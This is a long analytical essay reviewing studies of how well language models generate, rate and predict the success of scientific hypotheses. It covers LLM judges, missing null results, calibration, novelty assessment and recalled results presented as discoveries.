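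Social scientists gave AI hypotheses the lowest ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability. The researchers attribute this to scholars' disagreement about the basic theories, which leaves a model trained to reproduce the usual pattern with little to imitate. That may be right, but social scientists might also be stricter raters in general. Including a few human hypotheses in the survey would have shown which explanation was correct.

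Adoption scores were lower among frequently cited scientists, although they did not rate quality more harshly. The figures suggest that this scepticism is mainly found in social science, although the researchers describe it as common to all fields. Between the least and the most cited scientists, the adoption score drops by 0.51 in social science, compared with roughly 0.06 in biology, 0.07 in chemistry and 0.12 in medicine.

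A single rating is also an unreliable standard. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, collected 7,182 ratings from 57 researchers in two waves. Each researcher rated the same control idea repeatedly, and their judgments shifted. In the Chicago survey, each hypothesis received one rating from one author, so the survey can't show how much that rating would change if the author rated the hypothesis again.

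### Automated evaluators against the authors

Bao and colleagues also tested whether LLM judges could predict the authors' ratings. They gave three models the same instructions and scale as the authors: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini Deep Research, which searches the web. o4-mini Deep Research did best, but no judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the authors' ratings on any measure, so they account for at most about 12% of the variation in the authors' ratings. Noise in the authors' ratings explains some of the shortfall, but probably not all. If half of the variation in their ratings were noise, a judge that predicted their settled opinions perfectly would still reach a correlation of about 0.7.

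The judges' ratings also bunched in the upper middle of the scale, while the authors often used the extremes. When the researchers told the judges to give a 1 or a 9 where an idea deserved it, the standard deviation of the judges' ratings grew by only 0.33 points. Anyone who relies on such a judge will see mild approval for nearly every idea, including those an expert would reject.

A second test used 5,000 pairs of hypotheses in which the same author had rated one higher than the other. The evaluators had to pick the higher-rated one, and guessing would be right half the time.

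| Evaluator | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, scoring each idea | 30% | 36% | 43% |
| DeepSeek R1, scoring each idea | 41% | 40% | 48% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, scoring each idea | 43% | 41% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, choosing directly | 53% | 58% | 60% |
| DeepSeek R1, choosing directly | 55% | 56% | 60% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, choosing directly | 61% | 59% | 61% |
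| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3-8B), a general reward model | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| Reward model trained on authors' ratings, biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Reward model trained on authors' ratings, social science | 64% | 62% | 67% |

The first three rows fall below chance mostly because the scores were bunched. The judges often gave both hypotheses the same score, and a tie counted as a wrong answer. When the researchers asked directly which hypothesis was better, accuracy rose to between 53% and 61%, but the answers changed when the researchers swapped the order of the two hypotheses or asked which was worse. Simpler measures of novelty, such as how many unfamiliar word combinations a hypothesis contains, also performed close to chance.

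LLM judges may agree with one another for reasons that have little to do with quality. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) compared LLM and human expert judgments of which research questions were less obvious. The LLM judges agreed with each other 62% of the time and the experts agreed with each other 54% of the time, but the LLM judges agreed with the experts only 30% to 40% of the time. Bao and colleagues warn that judging AI ideas with AI could produce "an optimistic literature about itself".

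The last two rows of the table show the researchers' own evaluator, a reward model, which is a model trained to score texts as people would. They built it on Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and trained it on the authors' choices between pairs of hypotheses. It reached up to 69%. They compare this with 61% agreement between human reviewers, which they calculated from 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences.

This comparison doesn't show that the reward model is more reliable than a scientist. The 61% comes from reviews of complete papers, many of them in computer science. The papers in each pair also had different reviewers, so one strict reviewer could reverse their order. Each Chicago author rated all the hypotheses they compared, which removes that source of disagreement. Two biologists who rated the same five hypotheses might well agree more than 61% of the time, and Bao and colleagues call the figure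 a lower bound.

The researchers also included the author's own hypotheses in the reward model's prompt, and authors rate hypotheses similar to their own as more probable and less novel. The model could therefore score well partly by learning to measure how closely a hypothesis resembles the author's own. That would make it good at predicting an author's ratings, including any bias in them, but not necessarily at recognising true hypotheses.

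### The missing null hypotheses

Scientists sometimes set out to defend a null hypothesis, such as the claim that a popular supplement does not improve memory. Bao and colleagues built a program to recognise such claims and found that all 26 models made them less often than human authors, who themselves made them infrequently. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

The ordinary chat models gave very similar answers to the same puzzle. The reasoning models gave a wider range of answers, but hardly any of the additional ones were null hypotheses. The agents that could search the web also rarely proposed a null hypothesis.

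Bao and colleagues think the cause is what scientists write down. Journals prefer positive findings, and researchers leave failed experiments unpublished, so models learn from text in which claims of no effect are rare. A proposal that two things are unrelated is also interesting only when people expect a relationship, so a model needs to know a field's expectations to recognize where such a claim would matter.

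A simpler explanation is the prompt, which included instructions to be creative and to produce "publishable" and "novel" hypotheses. Null results are hard to publish, so a model could have avoided them by following the instructions. Removing those words would be an easy way to test this.

The comparison with people is also slightly unequal. The human hypotheses came from finished papers, whose authors knew their results and could present an unexpected absence of an effect as something they had predicted, while the models had no results to look at. The recognition program could also miss some of the human hypotheses that predict no effect. Its accuracy of 99.5% refers to examples that o3-mini wrote, with telltale phrases such as "no effect", and scientists often express the same claim less directly.

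Other evidence suggests that models tend not to reject hypotheses. According to The News International's *Can you trust AI with Science?*, researchers at Washington State University gave ChatGPT 700 hypotheses from published papers, and it correctly labelled the false ones only 16.4% of the time. Judging a hypothesis is a different task from proposing one, so this is indirect support at best.

### How missing nulls could inflate confidence

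A model that always claims an effect will be wrong whenever there isn't one. Mistakes can also stay in the literature if nobody proposes that an effect doesn't exist. When only one in ten tested hypotheses is true, more than a third of positive results are false at the conventional power and false-positive rate. A scientist who doubts one of these results could set out to show that the effect does not exist. If AI steers laboratories towards new positive claims, fewer scientists will do this, and readers will keep trusting the false results along with the true ones. An ordinary replication could also expose the error, so the damage depends on whether scientists also replicate less, which the survey did not examine.

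Bao and colleagues simulated a related problem, the loss of null results. In their model many studies measure the same effect, whose true size is $\theta$, with random error of standard deviation $\sigma$. Scientists publish every estimate above zero, but they suppress a share $s$ of the estimates below it. The average published estimate is then too high by

$$B = \sigma\,\frac{s\,\varphi(z)}{1 - s\,\Phi(-z)}, \qquad z = \frac{\theta}{\sigma}$$

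Here $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $z$, and $\Phi(-z)$ is the share of estimates that fall below zero. With $s = 0.98$, an effect of $2\sigma$ looks only $0.05\sigma$ too large, because few estimates fall below zero. When the true effect is zero, it looks like $0.77\sigma$.

Suppression also makes the published results more alike. For the nonexistent effect, their standard deviation shrinks from $\sigma$ to about $0.64\sigma$. A reader who averaged 30 such studies would get $0.77\sigma$ with a standard error of about $0.12\sigma$, which is more than six standard errors above zero. By the usual rules, the reader would be almost certain of an effect that doesn't exist, and each additional published study would increase that certainty.

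The simulation cannot show that AI is doing this, because the researchers chose the suppression rates, 90% for human research and 98% for fully automated research. They cite the survey in support, but the survey counted the hypotheses that models proposed. An experiment on a positive hypothesis can still find no effect, and a scientist can publish that result. Nobody measured how often researchers who use AI withhold such results.

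The simulated harm also depends on the comparison. The researchers score a field's knowledge as 1 minus its average squared error. A fully automated field scores 0.76 with no suppression of null results, 0.53 at the 90% rate assumed for human scientists, and 0.47 at the higher rate assumed for AI. AI's additional suppression therefore accounts for only 0.06 of the 0.29 drop. With the human settings throughout, including 3 studies per question instead of 30, the same formulas give about 0.50. On these assumptions, full automation leaves a field only slightly worse off than no AI at all, and a mix of human and AI research does better than either alone.

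The researchers also looked for the pattern in real publications by running their recognition program on the abstracts of 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. On average, 74% of the medical abstracts and 77% of the social science abstracts contained no null claim. This share had been falling, but it rose in both fields after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It rose more in medicine, where scientists use AI more.

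That timing fits the researchers' explanation, but it is a correlation based on two fields and one date. Another possible cause is a change in who publishes most. Persuasion's *the real reason science is broken* describes a study of over two million preprints in which scientists who used LLMs posted 36% to 60% more manuscripts. If those scientists already wrote mostly about positive findings, the share of abstracts without a null claim would rise even if nobody's hypotheses had changed. The end of the pandemic may also have changed the mix of medical papers around then.

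AI may also have changed the abstracts more than the research. If a scientist asks a chatbot to shorten an abstract, it could cut the sentence about a result that was not significant, even though the paper still reports that result. Comparing abstracts with the results sections of the same papers, before and after 2022, would show whether null findings are disappearing from the research or only from the abstracts.

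## How well models predict which hypotheses will hold

The Chicago scientists rated how believable each hypothesis sounded, but nobody tested the hypotheses. To find out whether a model can pick hypotheses that will hold, researchers need questions with known answers the model has not seen. They usually take recent papers, hide the results and ask the model to predict them.

### BrainBench

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, an early test of this kind. It pairs each of 200 abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience* with a version that neuroscientists had altered to report a different result. LLMs and human experts had to pick the original. Fifteen LLMs averaged 81.4% accuracy, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists. Answers from the experts who knew most about the topic were right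 66.2% of the time.

Luo and colleagues counted whichever version of an abstract had the lower perplexity as the model's choice. Perplexity is high when a model assigns low probability to the words in a text. They used the difference in perplexity between the two versions as a measure of the model's confidence, and choices made with higher confidence were more often correct. Calculating perplexity requires the model's internal probabilities, which developers of commercial models often keep private. BrainBench did not test the different kind of confidence that a chatbot reports in words when a scientist asks how sure it is.

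Luo and colleagues looked for signs that the models had memorised the abstracts and found none. It is less clear what skill the test measures. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that a version of GPT-2, a small, old model, also beat the experts after training on text in reverse order. A model can succeed by detecting that an altered result fits poorly with the rest of the abstract. This takes some grasp of how methods and results go together, since the models did much worse when they saw only the altered sentences. But a scientist choosing an experiment doesn't have two finished abstracts to compare, one of which is certain to be true.

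### Comparing two research ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, test models on a task closer to a real research decision. They give the model a goal, such as getting a chatbot to break its safety rules, and descriptions of two methods. The model then predicts which method will do better on a set of benchmarks.

The correct answers come from conference papers. An LLM extracted the methods and their scores and wrote descriptions that left out the results. Both methods in a pair come from the same paper's experiments, because scores from different papers may reflect different conditions. Each pair had to be compared on at least three benchmarks, and the winner is the method that did better on most of them. Sixteen students checked the 1,585 test pairs against the papers. In the last of four rounds of cross-checking, they still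 found errors in 2.5% of the sampled labels.

Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (trained it further) on 6,000 older pairs with the correct answers and let it search for related papers. Every test pair included at least one idea published after June 1, 2024, when GPT-4.1's original training data ends, and the search tool returned only papers from before that date. The fine-tuned system picked the winner 77% of the time. With the same search tool, GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning scored 51.9%, and reasoning models such as o3 scored about the same.

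The researchers describe the untrained models as no better than random guessing, but their scoring makes this hard to judge. Each model saw every pair in both orders, and a pair counted as correct only if the model chose the right idea both times. Tossing a coin each time would score 25%, while a consistent but useless rule, such as choosing the idea whose name comes first in the alphabet, would score about 50%. If GPT-4.1 had contradicted itself on 30% of the pairs, its 51.9% score would mean it was right on 74% of the rest. Some of the gain from fine-tuning may therefore come from better consistency rather than better judgment.

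Twenty-five NLP researchers attempted 45 of the pairs, with five people on each. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). The best experts for each topic, chosen after the results were known, got 27 right. With only 45 pairs, the system's true accuracy on this kind of question could be anywhere from about 50% to 77%, so its two-pair lead over the best experts is weak evidence that it predicts better than they do.

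In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, on pairs from public leaderboards. Each leaderboard ranks methods on one benchmark. One version of the model learned to name the winner directly. Another first learned to write explanations, then was trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded it when the answer after the explanation was correct. The table shows accuracy under the same strict scoring on NLP pairs like those in training, newer pairs from other fields, and Wen and colleagues' test pairs.

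| Model | NLP pairs | Newer pairs, other fields | Pairs from Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no extra training | 25% | 13% | 20% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to name the winner | 77% | 46% | 63% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain first | 71% | 49% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 61% | 46% | not tested |

The version that explained its choices did best on both unfamiliar sets, but its explanations became shorter and more superficial during training. For example, it would justify a choice by calling one idea "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. A fluent explanation may therefore be unsound even when the prediction is correct.

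### Why the accuracy may not carry over to new hypotheses

One reason is leakage, where the answer was already in the model's training data. Mule and colleagues' NLP test pairs come from the same years as their training pairs, and Qwen3 may have been trained on many of the papers before the researchers began. If the training data showed that a method became standard, the model is recalling the outcome rather than predicting it. Wen and colleagues' cutoff date gives better protection against leakage.

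On the newer pairs from other fields, where leakage is less likely, the accuracy of the Qwen3 model trained to name the winner fell from 77% to 46%. Leakage can't explain the whole drop, because the field changed along with the date, and the newer pairs also seem to be harder. GPT-5, which had no special training for the task, fell from 61% to 46%, and the newer set includes pairs with almost equal results, which Mule and colleagues had left out of the main set. Even so, both models scored below the roughly 50% that a consistent but useless rule would get, so these results give little reason to trust them on unfamiliar questions.

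Researchers usually publish a new method when it beats the older ones, so a model could also score well by working out which method is the paper's own. Wen and colleagues found that their system's accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea had won, and that adding the names of famous labs to the losing idea did not mislead it. They then tested 289 other superficial cues proposed by an LLM. For 34 of them, accuracy fell below 62% on pairs where the cue pointed to the wrong idea. The system somewhat favoured complex or specialised ideas, and the researchers say they cannot rule out that it relied on other irrelevant features. The tests also leave out ideas that failed and never appeared in a paper.

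The best test is on unpublished ideas. Wen and colleagues had access to 35 of the ideas that researchers carried out in the second Stanford study, and paired each with the existing method it was supposed to beat. After they removed ties, 33 pairs remained. The system picked the better method in 21 of them, or 63.6%. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Wen and colleagues also don't report how many of the new ideas failed. If 60% did, always picking the existing method would have scored 60%. The result is weak evidence that the system can select among new AI-generated ideas, although its 77% accuracy on published ones is solid.

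### Laboratory results and self-rated confidence

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) covers a broader task than predicting which of two machine learning methods wins. It tests how well models predict the outcomes of experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Specialists wrote 405 questions from papers published after March 31, 2025. Each question describes an experiment and asks for the result as a multiple-choice answer, a number or a short text. Fifteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered without web access.

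The models were right 14% to 26% of the time, and experts in the relevant subfields were right about 20% of the time. Someone who guessed on the multiple-choice questions and got the rest wrong would score roughly 10% to 13%. Most models and the experts therefore had some skill, but far too little to justify skipping an experiment.

The models and the experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were and how predictable the outcome was without running the experiment. Experts were right about 5% of the time when they gave the lowest predictability rating and about 80% of the time when they gave the highest. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave. An expert's predictions are therefore useful when the expert considers the outcome predictable, but a model's ratings don't help anyone decide which of its predictions to use.

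Models were more accurate on questions that experts had rated as predictable, so a laboratory could ask a specialist which outcomes are predictable before consulting a model. Background facts chosen by experts raised the models' accuracy by about 3 percentage points but hardly changed their confidence. When the models wrote their own background notes first, accuracy usually fell. An LLM judge that classified the mistakes found false certainty in an average of 43.6% of the wrong answers.

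### Recognising strong evidence

SciPredict mostly tests what a model can work out before any results are available. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) examines how models use results from related experiments. Each of its 96,000 cases states a biological hypothesis, for example that a certain drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in one line of cancer cells. The model then sees up to 16 results, such as the effect of a similar drug on the same gene, and estimates the probability that the hypothesis is true. The correct answer comes from an actual experiment that the model doesn't see.

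Given a random pair of one supported and one unsupported hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 would assign the supported one a higher probability about 75% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 74%. But their Brier scores were not significantly better than 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time. The main problem was that their probabilities were too low.

Igoe and colleagues call this underconfidence, but a model that gives a true hypothesis a 10% chance is very confident in the wrong answer. The models underestimated how likely the hypotheses were to be true. The study's design may partly explain this, because the researchers made exactly half of the hypotheses true. If most drugs leave most genes unaffected, a low starting probability would be sensible outside the benchmark. Telling the models to start from 50% modestly improved their calibration but made them worse at ranking the hypotheses.

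To separate the starting point from the use of evidence, the researchers measured how much each new result moved the model's log-odds:

$$w_k = \log\frac{p_k}{1-p_k} - \log\frac{p_{k-1}}{1-p_{k-1}}$$

Here $p_k$ is the model's probability after $k$ results. They compared these movements with how often the hypotheses proved true and summarised the comparison as a slope, $\beta$, which is 1 if the movements are the right size and below 1 if they are too large. At a slope of 0.5, a result that led the model to quadruple the odds should only have doubled them. Every model they tested had a slope below 1, from 0.13 for Qwen3 answering without reasoning to 0.89 for a version they had trained on the task, with Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in between. So the models doubted the hypotheses too much overall and still overreacted to single results. A research agent that overreacts in the same way could change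 its conclusion too much after one experiment.

Training on the cases, with a reward or penalty based on how close each probability was to the outcome, lowered the best Brier score to 0.177. The researchers also trained a model on two areas of biology and tested it on a third. It stayed calibrated, possibly because half of the hypotheses were true in every area, but it lost most of its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones.

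### Confidence in a model's own answers

Researchers have studied stated confidence more closely in general question answering, where the answers are easy to check. Many of them use the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, they sort the answers into groups, or bins, by stated confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

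$N$ is the number of answers, $|B_m|$ is the number in bin $m$, and the other two terms are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. Suppose a model is 90% confident in half of its answers and gets 70% of them right, and is 60% confident in the other half and gets 60% right. Its ECE is $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.1$. ECE doesn't show whether confidence was too high or too low.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They gave six open-weight models questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice set covering 57 subjects. Each question came with one proposed answer, shown either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message, and the model had to rate how likely that answer was to be correct. Confidence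 was on average 18 percentage points higher for the model's "own" answer when the models gave a percentage, and 27 points higher when they chose from phrases between "very low" and "very high". For GPT-5.2, the gaps were 11 and 22 points.

The researchers presented each of the four options in turn as the model's reply, so the models had not chosen most of these answers. Presenting an answer as a model's own was enough to raise the model's confidence in it, whether it was right or wrong. Confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, but when they were presented this way it added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on how the researchers asked. Presenting an answer as the user's made the models better calibrated. Doing the same might help when a research agent assesses its own hypothesis, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested only questions with objective answers.

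Overconfidence also depends on how hard the question is. The average overconfidence that Michael and colleagues found came mostly from hard questions, and nearly all the models were underconfident on an easy set of science trivia. In one test, models were given a person's sex and a minimum age, guessed the age at which the person would die, and stated the probability that the guess was close enough. Life tables gave the true probability. When the guess had to fall within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%.

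People show the same pattern, and it can arise simply because confidence responds too weakly to difficulty. Open research questions are hard, so we would expect overconfidence on them, and the false certainty in SciPredict fits this. But the error can also go the other way, as in the excessive doubt that Igoe and colleagues found, depending on the question and on how many of the hypotheses are true.

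### Readers and confident wording

Readers rarely see a probability, so they have to judge a model's confidence by its wording. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, told models to include a phrase such as "I think" or "It's definitely" in their answers to MMLU questions. GPT-4o's strongly confident answers were wrong about 15% of the time on average across five languages (11% in English, 18% in Mandarin). Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, was wrong in 49% of its strongly confident answers, which were no more accurate than its cautious ones.

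The researchers then showed bilingual participants difficult geography questions, each with only the opening words of an AI's reply, and asked them to decide whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer themselves. Participants relied on confidently worded replies often enough to run a high risk of accepting wrong answers. Hedging reduced their reliance, but less in Japanese than in English. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese, but because hedging had less effect there, the extra hedging did little to protect readers.

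Rathi and colleagues also report that people rely even more on plain statements, with no expression of confidence, than on emphatic ones. Models seldom express uncertainty unless asked, and scientific abstracts also state many findings plainly. But the experiment used trivia questions chosen so that participants would not know the answers. A scientist reading a claim in a familiar field can draw on knowledge of the field as well as the wording, and the experiment did not test how much that helps.

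## How models judge whether an idea is new

A model's wording also matters when a scientist asks it whether anyone has already studied an idea. The scientist may repeat finished work and announce it as new if the model misses an earlier paper, or drop a good question if the model exaggerates what earlier papers did. Researchers have found both errors, sometimes in the same model.

### Old methods in new words

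Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to assume that AI-generated research documents were plagiarized and to look for the sources. The Stanford reviewers, who rated AI ideas as more novel than human ones, had no such instruction. The experts examined 50 documents. Thirty-six were new proposals in the experts' own fields, which Gupta and Pruthi generated with the Stanford group's code. The rest were four proposals that the Stanford group published as examples and ten papers by The AI Scientist, an agent that writes complete machine learning papers.

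The experts scored each of the 50 documents from 1 to 5. A 5 meant that the proposed method matched existing methods step by step, and a 4 meant that much of it came from two or three earlier papers without credit. For every 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi emailed the earlier papers' authors and adjusted the score if those authors disagreed. The authors confirmed a score of 4 or 5 for 12 documents (24%), including seven with a 5. Including cases where the authors couldn't be reached raises the total to 18 (36%). The 12 confirmed cases were two of the four Stanford examples, three of the ten AI Scientist papers, and seven of the 36 new proposals.

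One of the Stanford examples, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", proposed a way to estimate how uncertain a language model is. Each part of its method corresponded to a part of a 2023 paper, and that paper's authors agreed that the two matched. The proposal's "resonance graph", for example, corresponded to the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix", a table of how strongly items are connected. The Stanford reviewers hadn't spotted the overlap.

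People who are told to look for copying may find more of it. Gupta and Pruthi acknowledge this, and in four cases the researchers who wrote the earlier papers lowered the score by two points or more. The 24% already includes those corrections, but these researchers can be biased too, since they may be quick to recognise their own ideas in someone else's work. The study also had no human proposals for comparison. Some would probably have scored a 4 as well, since plenty of human research combines two or three earlier methods. The study is good evidence that ordinary reviewers miss sources that a determined expert can find, but not that AI systems copy more than people do. The experts also had limited time, so they could have missed some copying.

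Automated detectors often missed copied research proposals when they had to find the source themselves. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise the methods of 480 papers as new proposals. A model given both the proposal and its source recognised the copying about 89% of the time. When the model had to find the source through the academic search engine Semantic Scholar, GPT-4o caught 68.5% of the copies and Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 51.3%. OpenScholar, which searches 45 million papers, and the commercial plagiarism checker Turnitin caught none of the 36 copies they received. Every proposal in this test was a copy, so the figures don't show how often a detector would flag original work as copied.

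### New questions that sound old

Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, found the opposite error, in which models present new research as if it were old. He took 40 research questions from papers newly accepted by the Conference on Language Modeling. The papers appeared after the models were trained, and he excluded them from the models' searches. He treated the questions as open because peer reviewers had accepted the work as new.

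Zyskind questioned each model in two ways. To get an ordinary answer, he wrote as a researcher about to start a project and asked whether anyone had already studied the question. In a separate session, he gave the model the papers it had found and required a YES or NO, with a probability. Two other AI models labelled each ordinary answer as "studied", "open" or "hedged". A hedged answer might call the question partly studied, or call it open but say that earlier papers had covered most of it.

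One research question was whether a model could predict which personal information someone would share in a conversation from a few of their past decisions. Asked whether this had been studied, GPT-6 Sol began its ordinary answer with "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open." In a separate judgment, it answered NO and gave a 30% probability that the question had been studied before. The paper it cited had tested other privacy settings and used much more of each person's history.

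The first three columns of figures below come from answers each model based on its own search. For the last two, every model received the same papers. A "rebuilt" answer is Zyskind's correction, explained below.

| System | Judged unstudied | Plainly called open | Gap in points | Plainly called open, same papers | Rebuilt answer, same papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 8% | 90 | 30% | 95% |
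| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 38% | 62 | 57% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 35% | 57 | 38% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 70% | 30 | 72% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 68% | 30 | 75% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 48% | 30 | 42% | 85% |

A model that always answered NO would score 100% in the first column, because all 40 questions were open. Zyskind therefore also tested a mixture of studied and open questions, on which the direct judgments were 89% to 99% accurate. When the model had the paper that answered a question, 88% to 100% of its ordinary answers also made clear that the question had been studied.

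The two answers differ because a YES or NO requires a verdict on the exact question, whereas an ordinary answer describes the nearby literature, and the models tended to exaggerate how much of the question that literature covered. They described 43 cited papers as near matches for the 40 open questions, but an independent check by GPT-6 Astra found that 34 of these papers differed from the questions in several important respects. When the models checked the same papers separately, usually with the full text, they rejected 31 of those 34 matches.

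Zyskind then replaced the closest paper in the models' reading with one that shared only the topic. Hedging fell from 61% to 33% of answers, though the share of questions that the models judged open hardly changed, from 97% to 91%. Hedging fell much less when a model remembered the missing paper.

Hedging isn't always a mistake, since a researcher needs to know about close earlier work even if the exact question is open. It is also unclear how much harm hedging does. Zyskind had AI models stand in for researchers, reading the answers and advising on the project. The models recommended explaining what the project would add after reading 84% of the answers that didn't plainly call the question open, compared with 23% of those that did. But they recommended dropping the project after only one of 240 answers. The exaggerated descriptions of earlier papers are a clearer fault, because the models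 themselves rejected most of them when they checked again.

Among 22 models that read identical papers, the more capable ones judged more accurately but had larger gaps. The correlation between capability and gap was 0.81. Some older models had small or even negative gaps only because they wrongly judged that open questions had already been studied. Among the 16 current models, the correlation was 0.59.

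Zyskind's correction uses a fixed template that states the model's direct judgment, then what the closest paper leaves unanswered according to the model's own check. Using its original search results, Astra plainly called open questions open 95% of the time, up from 8%. This rise was nearly guaranteed because the template begins with the direct judgment, which was nearly always NO. The template would state a wrong judgment just as plainly. In a more informative test, on 30 studied and 30 open questions, the share of answers that plainly gave the correct status rose from 47% to 88% for Astra and from 68% to 95% for Sonnet. Just telling the models to state their judgment first helped much less, because the rest of the answer still made the question sound partly answered.

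### Changing the prompt or the reading

The gap grew when Zyskind asked "Is this research question novel?", reaching 98 points for Astra and 82 for Sonnet. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) found in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* that small changes in a prompt could also reverse a model's choice between two ideas. Each pair contained one idea from a highly rated conference paper whose reviewers had praised its originality and one quick suggestion from Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one version of the prompt, the researchers told the model that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not. When they left that sentence out, GPT-5.4 changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs, and its accuracy fell by 52.6 points.

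The accuracy figure assumes that the human idea was always more novel. A computer science professor who judged 30 pairs without knowing the sources chose the human idea every time, though 30 pairs can't confirm the assumption for the whole set. The reversals are a problem even if the assumption is wrong, because two opposite verdicts on the same pair can't both be right.

Giving the models related papers to read didn't reliably help, and it caused errors in both directions. In one case, a model had correctly judged a combination of two concepts to be novel, but dismissed it after reading a separate paper on each concept. In another, a model had recognised an idea as a broad mixture of known parts, but then called it novel compared with the papers provided. Sternlicht and colleagues also let GPT-5.6 Sol search the literature without limit, but it scored 11 points lower than Claude Opus 4.6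 with five abstracts and cost ten times as much.

Judging novelty is difficult partly because it is a vaguer question than whether someone has done a particular study. Zyskind gave models 40 published questions and 40 altered versions that remained open, without the papers that answered the published ones. In random pairs of one studied and one open question, the models' stated probabilities of earlier study ranked the two correctly 84% of the time. Their novelty grades did so only 52% of the time, about as often as guessing.

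### Recall mistaken for discovery

A model may also reproduce a result from its training data without naming the source. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) describes how this happened to mathematicians working on a problem about error-correcting codes. GPT-5 proved one half of the answer and they found the other half. They thought they had settled a question that had interested them for years, but soon learned that Noga Alon had published the same result almost three years earlier, with exactly the proof GPT-5 gave.

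The mathematicians then asked GPT-5 Pro about the question in a fresh session, and it named Alon's paper. When they had earlier asked for a proof, it gave one without citing the paper. The match between the two proofs makes recall likely but doesn't establish it, because two people can independently derive the same short argument from a classical theorem.

Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, argues that outsiders can't determine whether a model discovered a result or recalled it while companies keep their training data private. Even with the data, a search could miss an earlier result stated in another language or formulation. In his account, false claims of novelty reach the literature when a model reports that it could not find a result and the user then declares it new. Mossel wants anyone who claims an AI discovery to release the training code, a searchable copy of the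 training data, the model and the full conversation. He doesn't estimate how often people mistake recalled results for discoveries.

One way to measure recall is to ask a model for the answer before showing it any data. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models this way on 118 published formulas, giving them only a description of the input and output variables. They counted a formula as recalled if at least three of five attempts matched it. Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the most, at 44.1%. Eleven formulas were recalled by all 14 models, and 46 were recalled by none. This measure of memory is only approximate, because models might be able to guess a few simple formulas from the variables alone.

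Huang and colleagues then altered the formulas, usually by adding terms, and let the models run simulated experiments to find the new versions. The models recovered at least the published form 92% of the time for the 11 formulas that every model had recalled, and 61% of the time for the 46 that none had recalled. But they recovered the complete altered law only 12% to 13% of the time in either group. GPT-6 did best, with 42% across all the tasks. A model that arrives at a known formula may therefore have learned little from the data, and changing the formula helps reveal this.

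Recall doesn't explain every success. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can rediscover published findings, compared tasks of similar difficulty from before and after the models' training cutoffs. The agents did not do consistently better on the older tasks. The samples were small and the cutoff dates approximate, so the comparison rules out only a strong effect of recall.

### The Discovery Certification Protocol

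Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, propose the Discovery Certification Protocol, a test that needs no access to the training data. It applies to results with a numerical score, such as how much a program reduces a computer's work, and uses fresh agents running the same model as the original agent. If the original agent could have produced its result from memory, a fresh agent may be able to do so without the experiments.

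Auditors first use hidden test data to check that the result beats a baseline by a useful margin. They then give fresh agents the same starting information, tools and budget, along with any web pages the original agent read. They withhold the record of the original run and all new measurements. If even one fresh agent gets nearly the same score by any valid method, the claim fails. In an optional third stage, pairs of agents continue from the same point. One agent in each pair receives real measurements and the other receives uninformative messages, which shows whether the measurements help.

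If none of $n$ fresh agents succeeds, the auditors calculate an upper limit on the chance that another one would:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - \alpha^{1/n}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the accepted risk that the true chance is higher than the limit. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and 96 failures, the limit is 4.7%, which doesn't rule out rare recall. If each attempt had a 1% chance of producing the answer, all 96 agents would fail 38% of the time.

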